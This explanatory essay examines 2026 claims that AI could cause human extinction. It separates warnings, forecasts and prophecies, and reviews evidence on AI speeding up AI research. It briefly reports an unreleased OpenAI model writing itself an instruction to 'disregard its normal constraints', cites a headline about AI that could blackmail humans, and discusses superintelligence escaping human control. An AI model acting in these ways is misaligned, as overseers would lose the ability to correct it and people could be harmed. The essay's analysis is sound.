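# Claims that AI will end humanity: warning, forecast or prophecy?

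## What is being claimed when people say AI could kill everyone?

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction is about systems that do not exist yet. The researchers, company executives and campaigners who make it expect developers to build AI far more capable than today's. They fear that nobody will be able to control it, and they think everyone could die as a result. The idea dates from the 1960s. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stated it publicly and very bluntly. People who repeat the claim often mean different things by it, and this alone causes some of the disagreement.

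### The terms

Extinction is the death of every human being. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told CNN that he means it literally, as "the last human drawing the last breath", in a September 2026 wire story that Scripps News carried. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would not be extinction, because it would leave about 830 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive, more than the world's population in 1700. So an argument that AI could help somebody start such a pandemic does not by itself show that AI could cause extinction.

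Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. For example, a dictatorship could use AI surveillance and automated police to make revolt permanently impossible. Even if nobody died when it took power and billions of people lived under it for thousands of years, humanity would have lost most of its prospects. A person's probability for existential catastrophe must therefore be at least as high as their probability for extinction, and it may be much higher.

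Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future, whether or not people die. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, has sketched a most hopeful future in which governments reach a global agreement on AI and people begin to colonise space. By CNN's account, the machines still end up in charge at some unspecified point, though the people are alive and apparently doing well. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026 and that week described his own fears, treating loss of control separately from death. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, and saying that if that happens "then most people could die". He expects the loss of control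 but says only that the deaths are possible, and of most people rather than all, so reporting this as a prediction of extinction would change both the outcome and the confidence.

Superintelligence, which Christiano expects to escape control, means an AI system better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many people who worry about it think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next ones more capable. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing that. An AI system can be misaligned without malice or superhuman ability. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the word to several incidents involving its own models, including one in which an unreleased model wrote itself an instruction to "disregard its normal constraints".

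The last term is p(doom), which began partly as a joke and means a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Speakers often don't say which catastrophe they mean, or by when. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Even one person's estimate can be described in different ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". A permanent dictatorship would fit the first description, but not the second as most readers would understand it.

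Surveys have the same problem. When the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, it asked about extinction and similarly severe outcomes together. The typical respondent put the chance at 5%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. That answer doesn't show how much of the 5% was for extinction.

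### From 1965 to 2025

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he was not forecasting extinction.

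Half a century later, Good's proviso became the main subject of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine would not automatically be docile, that an existential catastrophe was a plausible default result of an intelligence explosion, and that people would have to work out how to control the machine before it was built. The book gave the worry an academic vocabulary and a following in the technology industry.

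On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. These omissions are probably why so many people who disagree about all four could sign it. They also limit what anyone can infer from the list of names, because a signatory who put the chance of extinction at 1% could endorse the statement as sincerely as one who put it at 90%.

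Public interest then faded. In March 2026, the host of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalled that more than 30,000 people had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and that "we moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

Soares still held his view in September 2025, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title summarises their thesis that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This is a much stronger claim than the one-sentence statement of 2023, though it is conditional on someone building such a system.

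### The statements of September and October 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces at length, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it "could kill us all by the ...". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios.

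Much of the retelling of that sentence left out that Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believe, and that he wrote "could". He was also talking about future systems. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* a much nearer date, but for disempowerment rather than extinction, saying that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

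Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the same evening that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure is Hubinger's own estimate, not an official company one. It also covers a longer period than Coxon's remark, running to September 2036 rather than to around 2030.

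A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that more senior employees are generally more worried. The phrase in brackets includes outcomes that people survive, so his claim is not about extinction alone.

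Critics responded within days. Many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or as calculated fear marketing by a company weeks away from a stock-market listing that might value it at $2 trillion. Coxon had anticipated the charge ("This is not a marketing stunt"), and he had just quit his job at the company. Others criticized the claims themselves. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence were "handwaving" and could not justify legislation without a chain of physical evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove.

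The warning surfaced at the end of September in Anthropic's prospectus, the disclosure a company must make to investors before it first sells shares. Reuters reviewed the document before its publication, and its article *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October with that phrase in it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic attributed the concern to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers, regulators and others.

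This warning may mean less than it seems to, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Anthropic listed more than 90 pages of them. Still, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls it the first company in modern history to go to such extremes, and few firms would frighten their own investors merely as a formality. The wording is also weaker than what Anthropic's staff had written in September, because "existential" covers more than extinction and the phrase includes no figure or date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays the danger down. This is hard to reconcile with the marketing theory, under which one would expect the company to give stronger warnings than its employees.

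Soares spoke again in October, in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026) reported on 27 October that Soares had stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago. Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* quotes him as saying, "We probably don't have a decade on the clock", and he put the chance that humanity lacks another decade at "more than 50%". Some outlets reported this as a certainty. The headline of Wilkins's *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026), for example, describes him as "so sure" that everyone will die. In the same interview, however, Soares said of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable." Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that remark and his proposed remedy,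 which is to stop training general-purpose AI systems.

### How strong the claims are

These speakers differ in what they claim, not just in how strongly they feel. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in May 2026 of a "non-zero chance" that AI could kill everyone on the planet. Taken literally, that phrase includes even a one-in-a-billion chance. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is much closer to claiming certainty.

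| Form of the claim | What it commits the speaker to | Who has made it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rule it out | A probability above zero, however small | Clark |
| It could happen | A danger the speaker takes seriously, without a figure | Coxon; Marks; Anthropic's prospectus (for existential risks) |
| It has a stated probability | A figure, and a date if the speaker is careful | Hubinger (over 10% in ten years); Soares (over 50% in ten years) |
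| It is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence | A link between building and dying, and nothing about whether anyone will build | Yudkowsky and Soares in their book |
| It will happen | Extinction whatever anybody does | Hardly anyone prominent |

Soares appears twice, and the two entries are consistent. If we ignore other ways AI might kill everyone, and any delay between building the system and dying from it, the probability of extinction within ten years is the probability that somebody builds a superintelligence in that time, multiplied by the probability that everyone dies if they do. If the second probability were, for illustration, 95%, the product would pass 50% once the chance of somebody building a superintelligence passed about 53%. So a person can be almost sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but far less sure that everyone will die, because governments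 might prevent it from being built. A person can also expect extinction and still believe that governments could prevent it, just as a doctor may expect a patient to die after refusing an operation that would have saved him.

The closest claim to a flat "it will happen" is the 99.99% that Axios attributes to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Axios gives the figure with no date or condition. But Yampolskiy has also argued for years against building superintelligence at all, which suggests he thinks the choice makes a difference. Larsen told CNN that superintelligence is "going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it", which would be a prophecy without the "unless" clause.

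People disagree about what to do at least as much as they disagree about the probabilities. Some, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, want governments to stop the training of ever more capable general-purpose systems but allow narrow ones, for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. Others, including many who build the technology, want a slower pace. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. Others, among them the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, see AI as an ordinary technology and expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, under laws and institutions that people can adapt as they go. Still others put present harms first. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, which cites *Nature*, many researchers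 regard dangers such as disinformation and the use of AI in war as more immediate and more probable than extinction.

People do not always stay in one camp. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that he was optimistic about agreements between American companies on the pace of development. A few lines later, he wrote that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

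## What separates a warning from a forecast and from a prophecy?

A warning is a statement that harm will or may follow unless somebody acts, made to get them to act. Coxon's post is a warning because he suggests a temporary ban, which shows that he hoped to change what happens. A forecast is a probability for a defined event by a stated date, and the forecaster has to allow for how people are likely to act. A prophecy is an unconditional statement of what will happen. Critics such as Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND also call a prediction of extinction a prophecy when they think it rests on authority and can't be tested.

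A volcanologist worried about a village could warn the villagers that the next eruption will kill them if they stay. She could forecast a 30% chance that the volcano kills somebody there by December, which would require her to guess how many people will leave. Or she could prophesy that the volcano will kill them all. If everyone leaves before lava buries the houses, her warning was correct and her prophecy was false. Her forecast is harder to judge, because an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen.

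| | Form | Purpose | When the speaker is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Conditional: the harm will or may follow unless people act | To change the outcome | Inaction would not have brought the harm, or the danger, that the speaker described |
| Forecast | A probability, an event and a date | To describe the outcome | Events that the forecaster puts at 10% happen much more or less often than one time in ten |
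| Prophecy | Unconditional | To describe the outcome, though the prophet may hope to change it | The event does not happen |

One statement can fit two categories. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade has the form of a forecast, but he posted it in support of Coxon, and many readers took it as a warning. It is therefore more useful to classify claims than people.

### "If anyone builds it" and "someone will build it"

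The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, like the label on a bottle of poison. The claim would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and people survived. If governments stopped everyone from building one, human survival would not be evidence against the claim.

Whether somebody will build a superintelligence is a different question, and an answer to it is a forecast. Soares's figure of more than 50% within ten years depends on such a forecast, because somebody must build a superintelligence before it can kill anyone. The evidence for the forecast is mostly about companies, investors, computer chips and governments, while the evidence for the title's claim is about how AI systems behave and whether people can control them. You could accept the forecast and reject the title's claim if, for example,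 you think a superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and follow instructions.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that only conditional predictions belonged to science. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he held that a scientific prediction has the form "if you want A, do B", which people can test by doing B, while the prophecies he condemned have the form "A will happen". He was criticising historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scholar can predict its future course. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he allows predictions that certain developments will occur "under certain conditions". He rules out predicting history insofar as it depends on the growth of knowledge, because if people could know today what they will discover only tomorrow, they would already have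 discovered it.

The book's title meets this standard better than the forecast does. The arrival date of a superintelligence depends heavily on future discoveries. The title's claim depends on them less, because Yudkowsky and Soares limit it to systems built with anything like present methods and understanding. If researchers learned how to control a superintelligence, the claim would no longer apply.

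The forecast can still have value despite Popper's argument, because people can give sensible odds that somebody will discover something without knowing what the discovery will be. In 1962, a well-informed person could have estimated the chance of a Moon landing by 1970 without being able to design the lander. A separate problem is that testing the title's claim in the way Popper recommends would mean building the machine and seeing whether everyone dies.

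### Predictions that change what happens

The distinction between warnings and forecasts matters more because predictions can affect the events they describe. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) illustrated how large this effect can be with a story about a bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent and well run. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and some depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms others, who join it, and by the end of the week the bank has failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He also noted that the false prophet can cite the collapse as proof that he was right all along. This does not happen in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

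In a footnote, Merton named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy", now more often called a self-defeating prediction. People believe it, change what they do, and so prevent what it describes. In 1936 he had given the example of Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly as a result, and their unions slowed the trend. Marx's theory could also be self-fulfilling, as Biggs (2011) points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, because if enough people believe its prediction of a revolution, they could start one.

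Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and the family's attempts to escape this bring it about. Popper also used the term for predictions that help prevent the predicted event. In one of his examples, an analyst predicts that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Everyone sells on the third day to avoid the fall, so prices drop a day early and the prediction is false.

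If publishing a prediction can make it fail, its failure does not show that the theory behind it was mistaken. This is a problem for anyone who, like Popper, thinks that scientists learn by finding out which predictions fail. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that Popper never managed to remove the inconsistencies this created in his work.

The two claims about superintelligence differ here too. How a superintelligence built with today's methods would treat people is mostly like the comet, because it depends little on how many people have read Yudkowsky and Soares. Whether anyone builds it is more like the bank run. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that his former colleagues at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If every leading company reasons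 like this, the belief that somebody will build a superintelligence helps to make it true. Merton described the same process in two nations that believe war is "inevitable" and arm against each other until war breaks out.

The match is imperfect because Biggs counts something as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if at least some of the people involved don't see that their own belief helped produce the result. The depositors thought they were fleeing a bank that was already failing, but Coxon's account suggests that people at Anthropic know quite well that they are taking part in a race.

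### Jonah, Jonas and Dupuy

A religious prophecy can also be a warning. In the biblical Book of Jonah, God sends the prophet Jonah to the Assyrian city of Nineveh, where he announces that it will be overthrown in forty days. He doesn't say that anything could prevent this. The king and his people fast and repent anyway, and God spares the city. Jonah is furious, and complains that he ran away when God first called him because he expected God to relent.

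Jonah's announcement to Nineveh had the form of a prophecy, and it was false. By the test in the Book of Deuteronomy, a prophet whose prediction does not come true was not speaking for God. But the announcement worked as a warning, and the people of Nineveh evidently took it as conditional, though Jonah had stated no condition. The Book of Jeremiah gives the general rule that God will not carry out a threat against a nation if it turns from evil. So even if a claim about AI has the form of a prophecy, the speaker may not think the outcome is settled.

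The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic modern defence of prophesying doom in order to prevent it in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his remark that the prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming". He added that it would be extremely unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. Jonas was writing mainly about the power of modern technology to damage nature and alter human beings. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains that he thought fear could be informative because people know what they do not want much sooner than they know what they want, so they can discover what they value by imagining its loss. He drew from this a rule that decisions should give bad prognoses priority over good ones.

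Jonas's defence has a weakness, because if the purpose of a warning is to make people act, the warner has a motive to exaggerate. Jonas raised the possibility that leaders facing ecological ruin might need what Plato called a "noble lie". Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, argues that Jonas was trying to make readers dread such a government enough to change their habits while they still had a choice, and was not seriously proposing government by deception. This reading is kinder to Jonas, but it should make his readers more suspicious, because it means that he described a grim possibility partly for its effect on them. A listener who suspects an AI researcher of doing the same has good reason to discount what the researcher says.

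Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who admires Jonas, thinks that adding an "unless" can defeat the purpose. In *How to Think About Catastrophe* (published in French in 2002), he argues that people fail to act because they do not believe what they know, not because they lack information. They treat the catastrophe as one possible future among several. If they expect prevention to succeed, they expect the catastrophe never to happen, and it is hard to make sacrifices to avoid something that feels unreal. Dupuy therefore proposes that people treat the catastrophe as fated and reason backwards from it to what they should do now.

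This looks contradictory, because nobody can prevent a catastrophe that is fated. Dupuy answers by building a small uncertainty into the fate itself, so that people regard the catastrophe as their destiny barring an accident, and live so that the accident keeps happening. His model is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks has worked, so far as it has, because both sides saw annihilation as always about to happen and not merely as one option among others.

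Dupuy may be right that people find it hard to believe in a disaster they expect to avoid, but his remedy is worse than the problem. It requires speakers to claim more than their evidence supports, and anyone who takes "fated" literally has no reason to act. It also removes the fair test that a conditional claim allows. A speaker who says extinction is coming whatever happens is wrong if people survive, even if they survive because they listened. Soares is much closer to Jonas, since he says extinction is not inevitable and names the policy he thinks would prevent it.

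### How survival bears on a heeded warning

A calculation with invented numbers shows why Jonas thought it unfair to mock the alarmists. Suppose that without any warning, somebody will build a superintelligence with probability 0.8, and that if they do, it kills everyone with probability 0.5. The risk of extinction is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Now suppose someone warns of this risk, governments listen, and the probability that somebody builds it falls to 0.2. The risk of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

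People now survive with probability 0.9 if the warner was right about the danger, and with probability 1 if there was never any danger. Survival is almost as likely in the first case as in the second, so it is only weak evidence against the warner. A listener who first thought the two cases equally likely, and then sees people survive, should lower the chance that the warner was right from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47%.

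Other outcomes would tell the listener more:

| What happens | Chance of survival if the warner was right | Listener's new probability that the warner was right |
|---|---|---|
| Governments heed the warning and people survive | 0.90 | 47% |
| Governments ignore the warning and people survive | 0.60 | 38% |
| Somebody builds a superintelligence and people survive | 0.50 | 33% |
| The same, but the warner had put the chance of death at 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

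The last row is closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Their claim is hard to refute as long as nobody builds a superintelligence, but it would become very hard to defend soon after somebody built one and survived. The same outcome would count much less against a more cautious warner's estimate of 50%, so bold claims have the advantage that events can provide stronger evidence against them.

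A warning can state the risk if nobody acts on it, but a forecast has to account for how people will respond to it. If the risk is 40% before publication, and publishing that figure leads governments to act and cut the risk to 10%, then 40% was a poor forecast, although it was a good estimate of the risk if they had not acted. Publishing 10% may be no better, since such a reassuring figure could lead governments to relax.

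In 1954, the American social scientist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster facing this problem can in principle publish an election forecast that stays correct after voters react to it, provided that their reactions vary smoothly with the published figure. To apply the same idea here, suppose that each percentage point of published risk lowers the probability that somebody builds the system by 1.5 points. Publishing 40% lowers it from 80% to 20%, as before. A forecast *r* that stays correct must satisfy *r* = 0.5 × (0.8 − 1.5*r*), which gives about 0.23. If the forecaster publishes 23%, the probability of building falls to about 46%, and half of that is 23%. An honest forecaster would therefore publish 23%, while an honest warner would say that the risk is 40% unless people act, and would be delighted to see it fall to 10%.

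In practice, the warning may also change the second number, the chance of death if a superintelligence is built. It might prompt work that makes a superintelligence safer, or it might lead to a ban that stops only the careful developers and leaves a few reckless ones to build it. If a ban raised that chance to 0.9, the risk after the warning would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is less than half of the original 0.40 but nearly twice the result of the simple calculation.

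### What a warner has to specify

The obvious objection is that this reasoning lets a warner claim to have been right whatever happens, since the warner can credit the warning if people survive. A fraud who invented a danger could use the same defence, and people's survival would hardly be evidence of the fraud.

Warners can answer this objection only by committing to four things in advance. First, they should state the condition precisely enough that people can recognise it. Otherwise, if a very capable system arrives and nothing terrible happens, they can say it was not a real superintelligence. Second, they should describe the steps that would lead to the harm, so that others can check the early steps before the final one. Third, they should give a date, because without one they can always claim to have been early. For a conditional claim, this means saying how soon after the condition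 is met the harm should follow. Finally, they should name the remedy. If a warner asks for a worldwide halt and governments pass only paperwork requirements, the warner cannot later claim that a halt saved everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares do fairly well on this list. They name a condition and a remedy, and much of their book is about the mechanism, but they are vaguer about how long people would have left after somebody built the system. Hubinger gave an event, a date and a probability, and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. However, the post with his figure named no remedy, so readers couldn't tell from the post alone what heeding him would involve. Clark's "non-zero chance" has none of the four, and no outcome could show it to be wrong. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) adds another useful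 demand, that forecasters explain which observations would change their estimate.

Even a warner who does all this may never be vindicated. Biggs writes that to show a belief changed an outcome, you have to show that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Sociologists can sometimes do this by experiment. For example, researchers have told teachers that randomly chosen pupils have great potential, then compared those pupils' progress with that of their classmates. A heeded warning about AI can't be tested this way, because there is no second Earth on which governments ignored it. The warner could usually claim only that the warning was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

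### Predictions as bids for power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's institute for AI ethics, is more interested in what people use such predictions for than in whether they are correct. In *Prophecy* (2026), she traces prediction from ancient oracles to AI and argues that it is often a way of gaining power. In her view, a prediction is a guess that people mistake for a fact, and the predictor's wishes usually influence it. The Irish Times quotes her as writing that "the future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". She argues that people who believe a prediction plan around it and so help bring about the future the predictor wanted.

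She told The Irish Times that the attention and panic around extinction forecasts increase the danger. Frightened people can become paralysed, or may give power to undeserving people in return for a promise of safety. She also warned against technology companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk".

Véliz's argument is most convincing when the prediction is unconditional. If a superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, the remaining question is who should control it, and every company building one names itself. Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as thinking they must build it because nobody else can be trusted to, which fits Véliz's account very well. The argument is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to forbid everyone from building it and claim no right to build it themselves. Their policy would still give governments a good deal of power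 to inspect and punish, which should also concern people who share Véliz's worry.

But a prediction can be a bid for power and still be true. A surgeon who says you will die without an operation gains money and authority if you believe her, but you should still find out whether she is right. Véliz's argument gives people a reason to check a prediction independently, especially when the predictor would benefit from being believed, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is true. Her own claim that panic raises the risk is a warning by the definitions above, because it is a conditional prediction meant to change how people behave.

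### How "within the next decade" became "by 2030"

The article in which The Irish Times interviewed Véliz opens with a forecast that nobody made. According to the article, a "whistleblower" researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans before the next football World Cup, in 2030, at more than 10%.

This combines Coxon's date, the end of the decade, with Hubinger's probability, which was for the ten years to September 2036. The mistake probably arose because both men used the word "decade" but meant different periods. The combined claim is more alarming than either original.

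Other outlets did the same. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the combined claim to Coxon in the headline, although the summary below correctly gives Hubinger's figure and his ten-year period. The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* begins by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. Only Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade, and a few sentences later the article reports Hubinger's estimate as covering the next ten years.

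The period was not difficult to report correctly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept it in the opening sentence. The headline's wording has a smaller problem, because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is not quite the same as a 10% chance that it will. Hubinger's post also combined "could" with a percentage, but he most likely meant the chance that it will happen.

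Changing the date greatly changes the size of the claim. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about a 22% chance over the full ten years. A constant yearly risk is only an illustration. Hubinger might think that most of the danger comes before 2031, but an editor cannot tell from his post how he would divide his figure between earlier and later years.

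Davila Montenegro, a physicist who writes about science communication, explains why a date needs its own evidence. Predicting that dangerous AI will kill people by 2030 takes more support than predicting that it will exist by then. The forecaster must also argue that developers will deploy it, that it will defeat the safeguards, and that all this will happen in the time remaining. He asks editors to keep qualifying words such as "could" in their headlines and to tell readers whether a probability comes from a model or from one person's judgment.

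If humanity is still here in January 2031, people who remember the false deadline in the headlines may conclude that Hubinger was wrong, even though his forecast will still have more than five years to run. Survival would be weak evidence against him even if he had given the earlier date, because his forecast would have allowed up to a 90% chance of it.

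## Can AI become far more capable than people?

The argument that AI could kill everyone starts from three claims. The capability claim is that developers can build a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The timing claim is that they will do so, possibly within years. The power claim is that the system's greater ability would let it get its way even if people tried to stop it.

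Evidence that AI can become far more capable than people may be weak evidence that it will do so soon, or that it will gain power over them. Human brains are physical objects that evolved under tight limits on size and energy, so it would be surprising if nothing could ever think better than they do. But someone who accepts this can still expect superintelligence not to arrive until the 22nd century. Being better than people at something also does not always bring power. For example, chess programs have been far better than the best human players for about twenty years, and they have no power over anyone.

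### How AI could speed up AI research

The timing claim depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, because without it people would have to make all the discoveries themselves. The process would work like this:

1. A company trains a model that can do some of its researchers' work, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.
2. The company runs many copies of the model, and its research goes faster.
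3. The company therefore finishes a better model sooner than its staff could have done alone.
4. The better model does a larger share of the research, which speeds it up again.

Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much faster each new model makes research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. As an invented example, suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each new model doubles the speed of research. The table shows how many months each improvement would then take.

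| Work needed for each improvement, compared with the last | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Twice as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

In the first row, even an endless series of improvements would fit into 48 months. Something would stop the improvements before then, but AI could change enormously in those four years. In the last row, progress slows even though AI keeps making the research faster.

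The assumption that research speed doubles each time may also be too optimistic. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a company with a thousand times as many ideas can't test them all on the same chips. Training a large model takes weeks or months, however clever its designer is. If a team spends half its time on work that AI can't speed up, doing the other half instantly would only double its output. Commenters discussed this limit on the forum LessWrong, under Thomas Kwa's post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. One said AI let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

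AI could partly make up for the shortage of computing power if it became better than people at choosing which experiments to run, a skill researchers call "research taste". A lab with excellent taste might learn as much from ten experiments as a mediocre one does from a hundred. This is why forecasters care so much about whether AI can pick good research questions as well as write code.

### The evidence that research is speeding up

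Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a normal human technician. It also cited a survey, published that March by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

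The remark about AI agents is now badly out of date. The survey's respondents could still prove right, since they were asked only about scaling up the methods of early 2025, and developers have kept changing their methods. But they had not seen the models of 2026, so their answers are poor evidence about the current state of AI.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tracked progress since then using a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days in 2025. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

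*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company could do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters would face this problem even if they could measure time horizons perfectly.

AI companies have published their own figures, which are more direct but harder to trust. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It has also surveyed its staff about how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of this kind for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR added that its own past research showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

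The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

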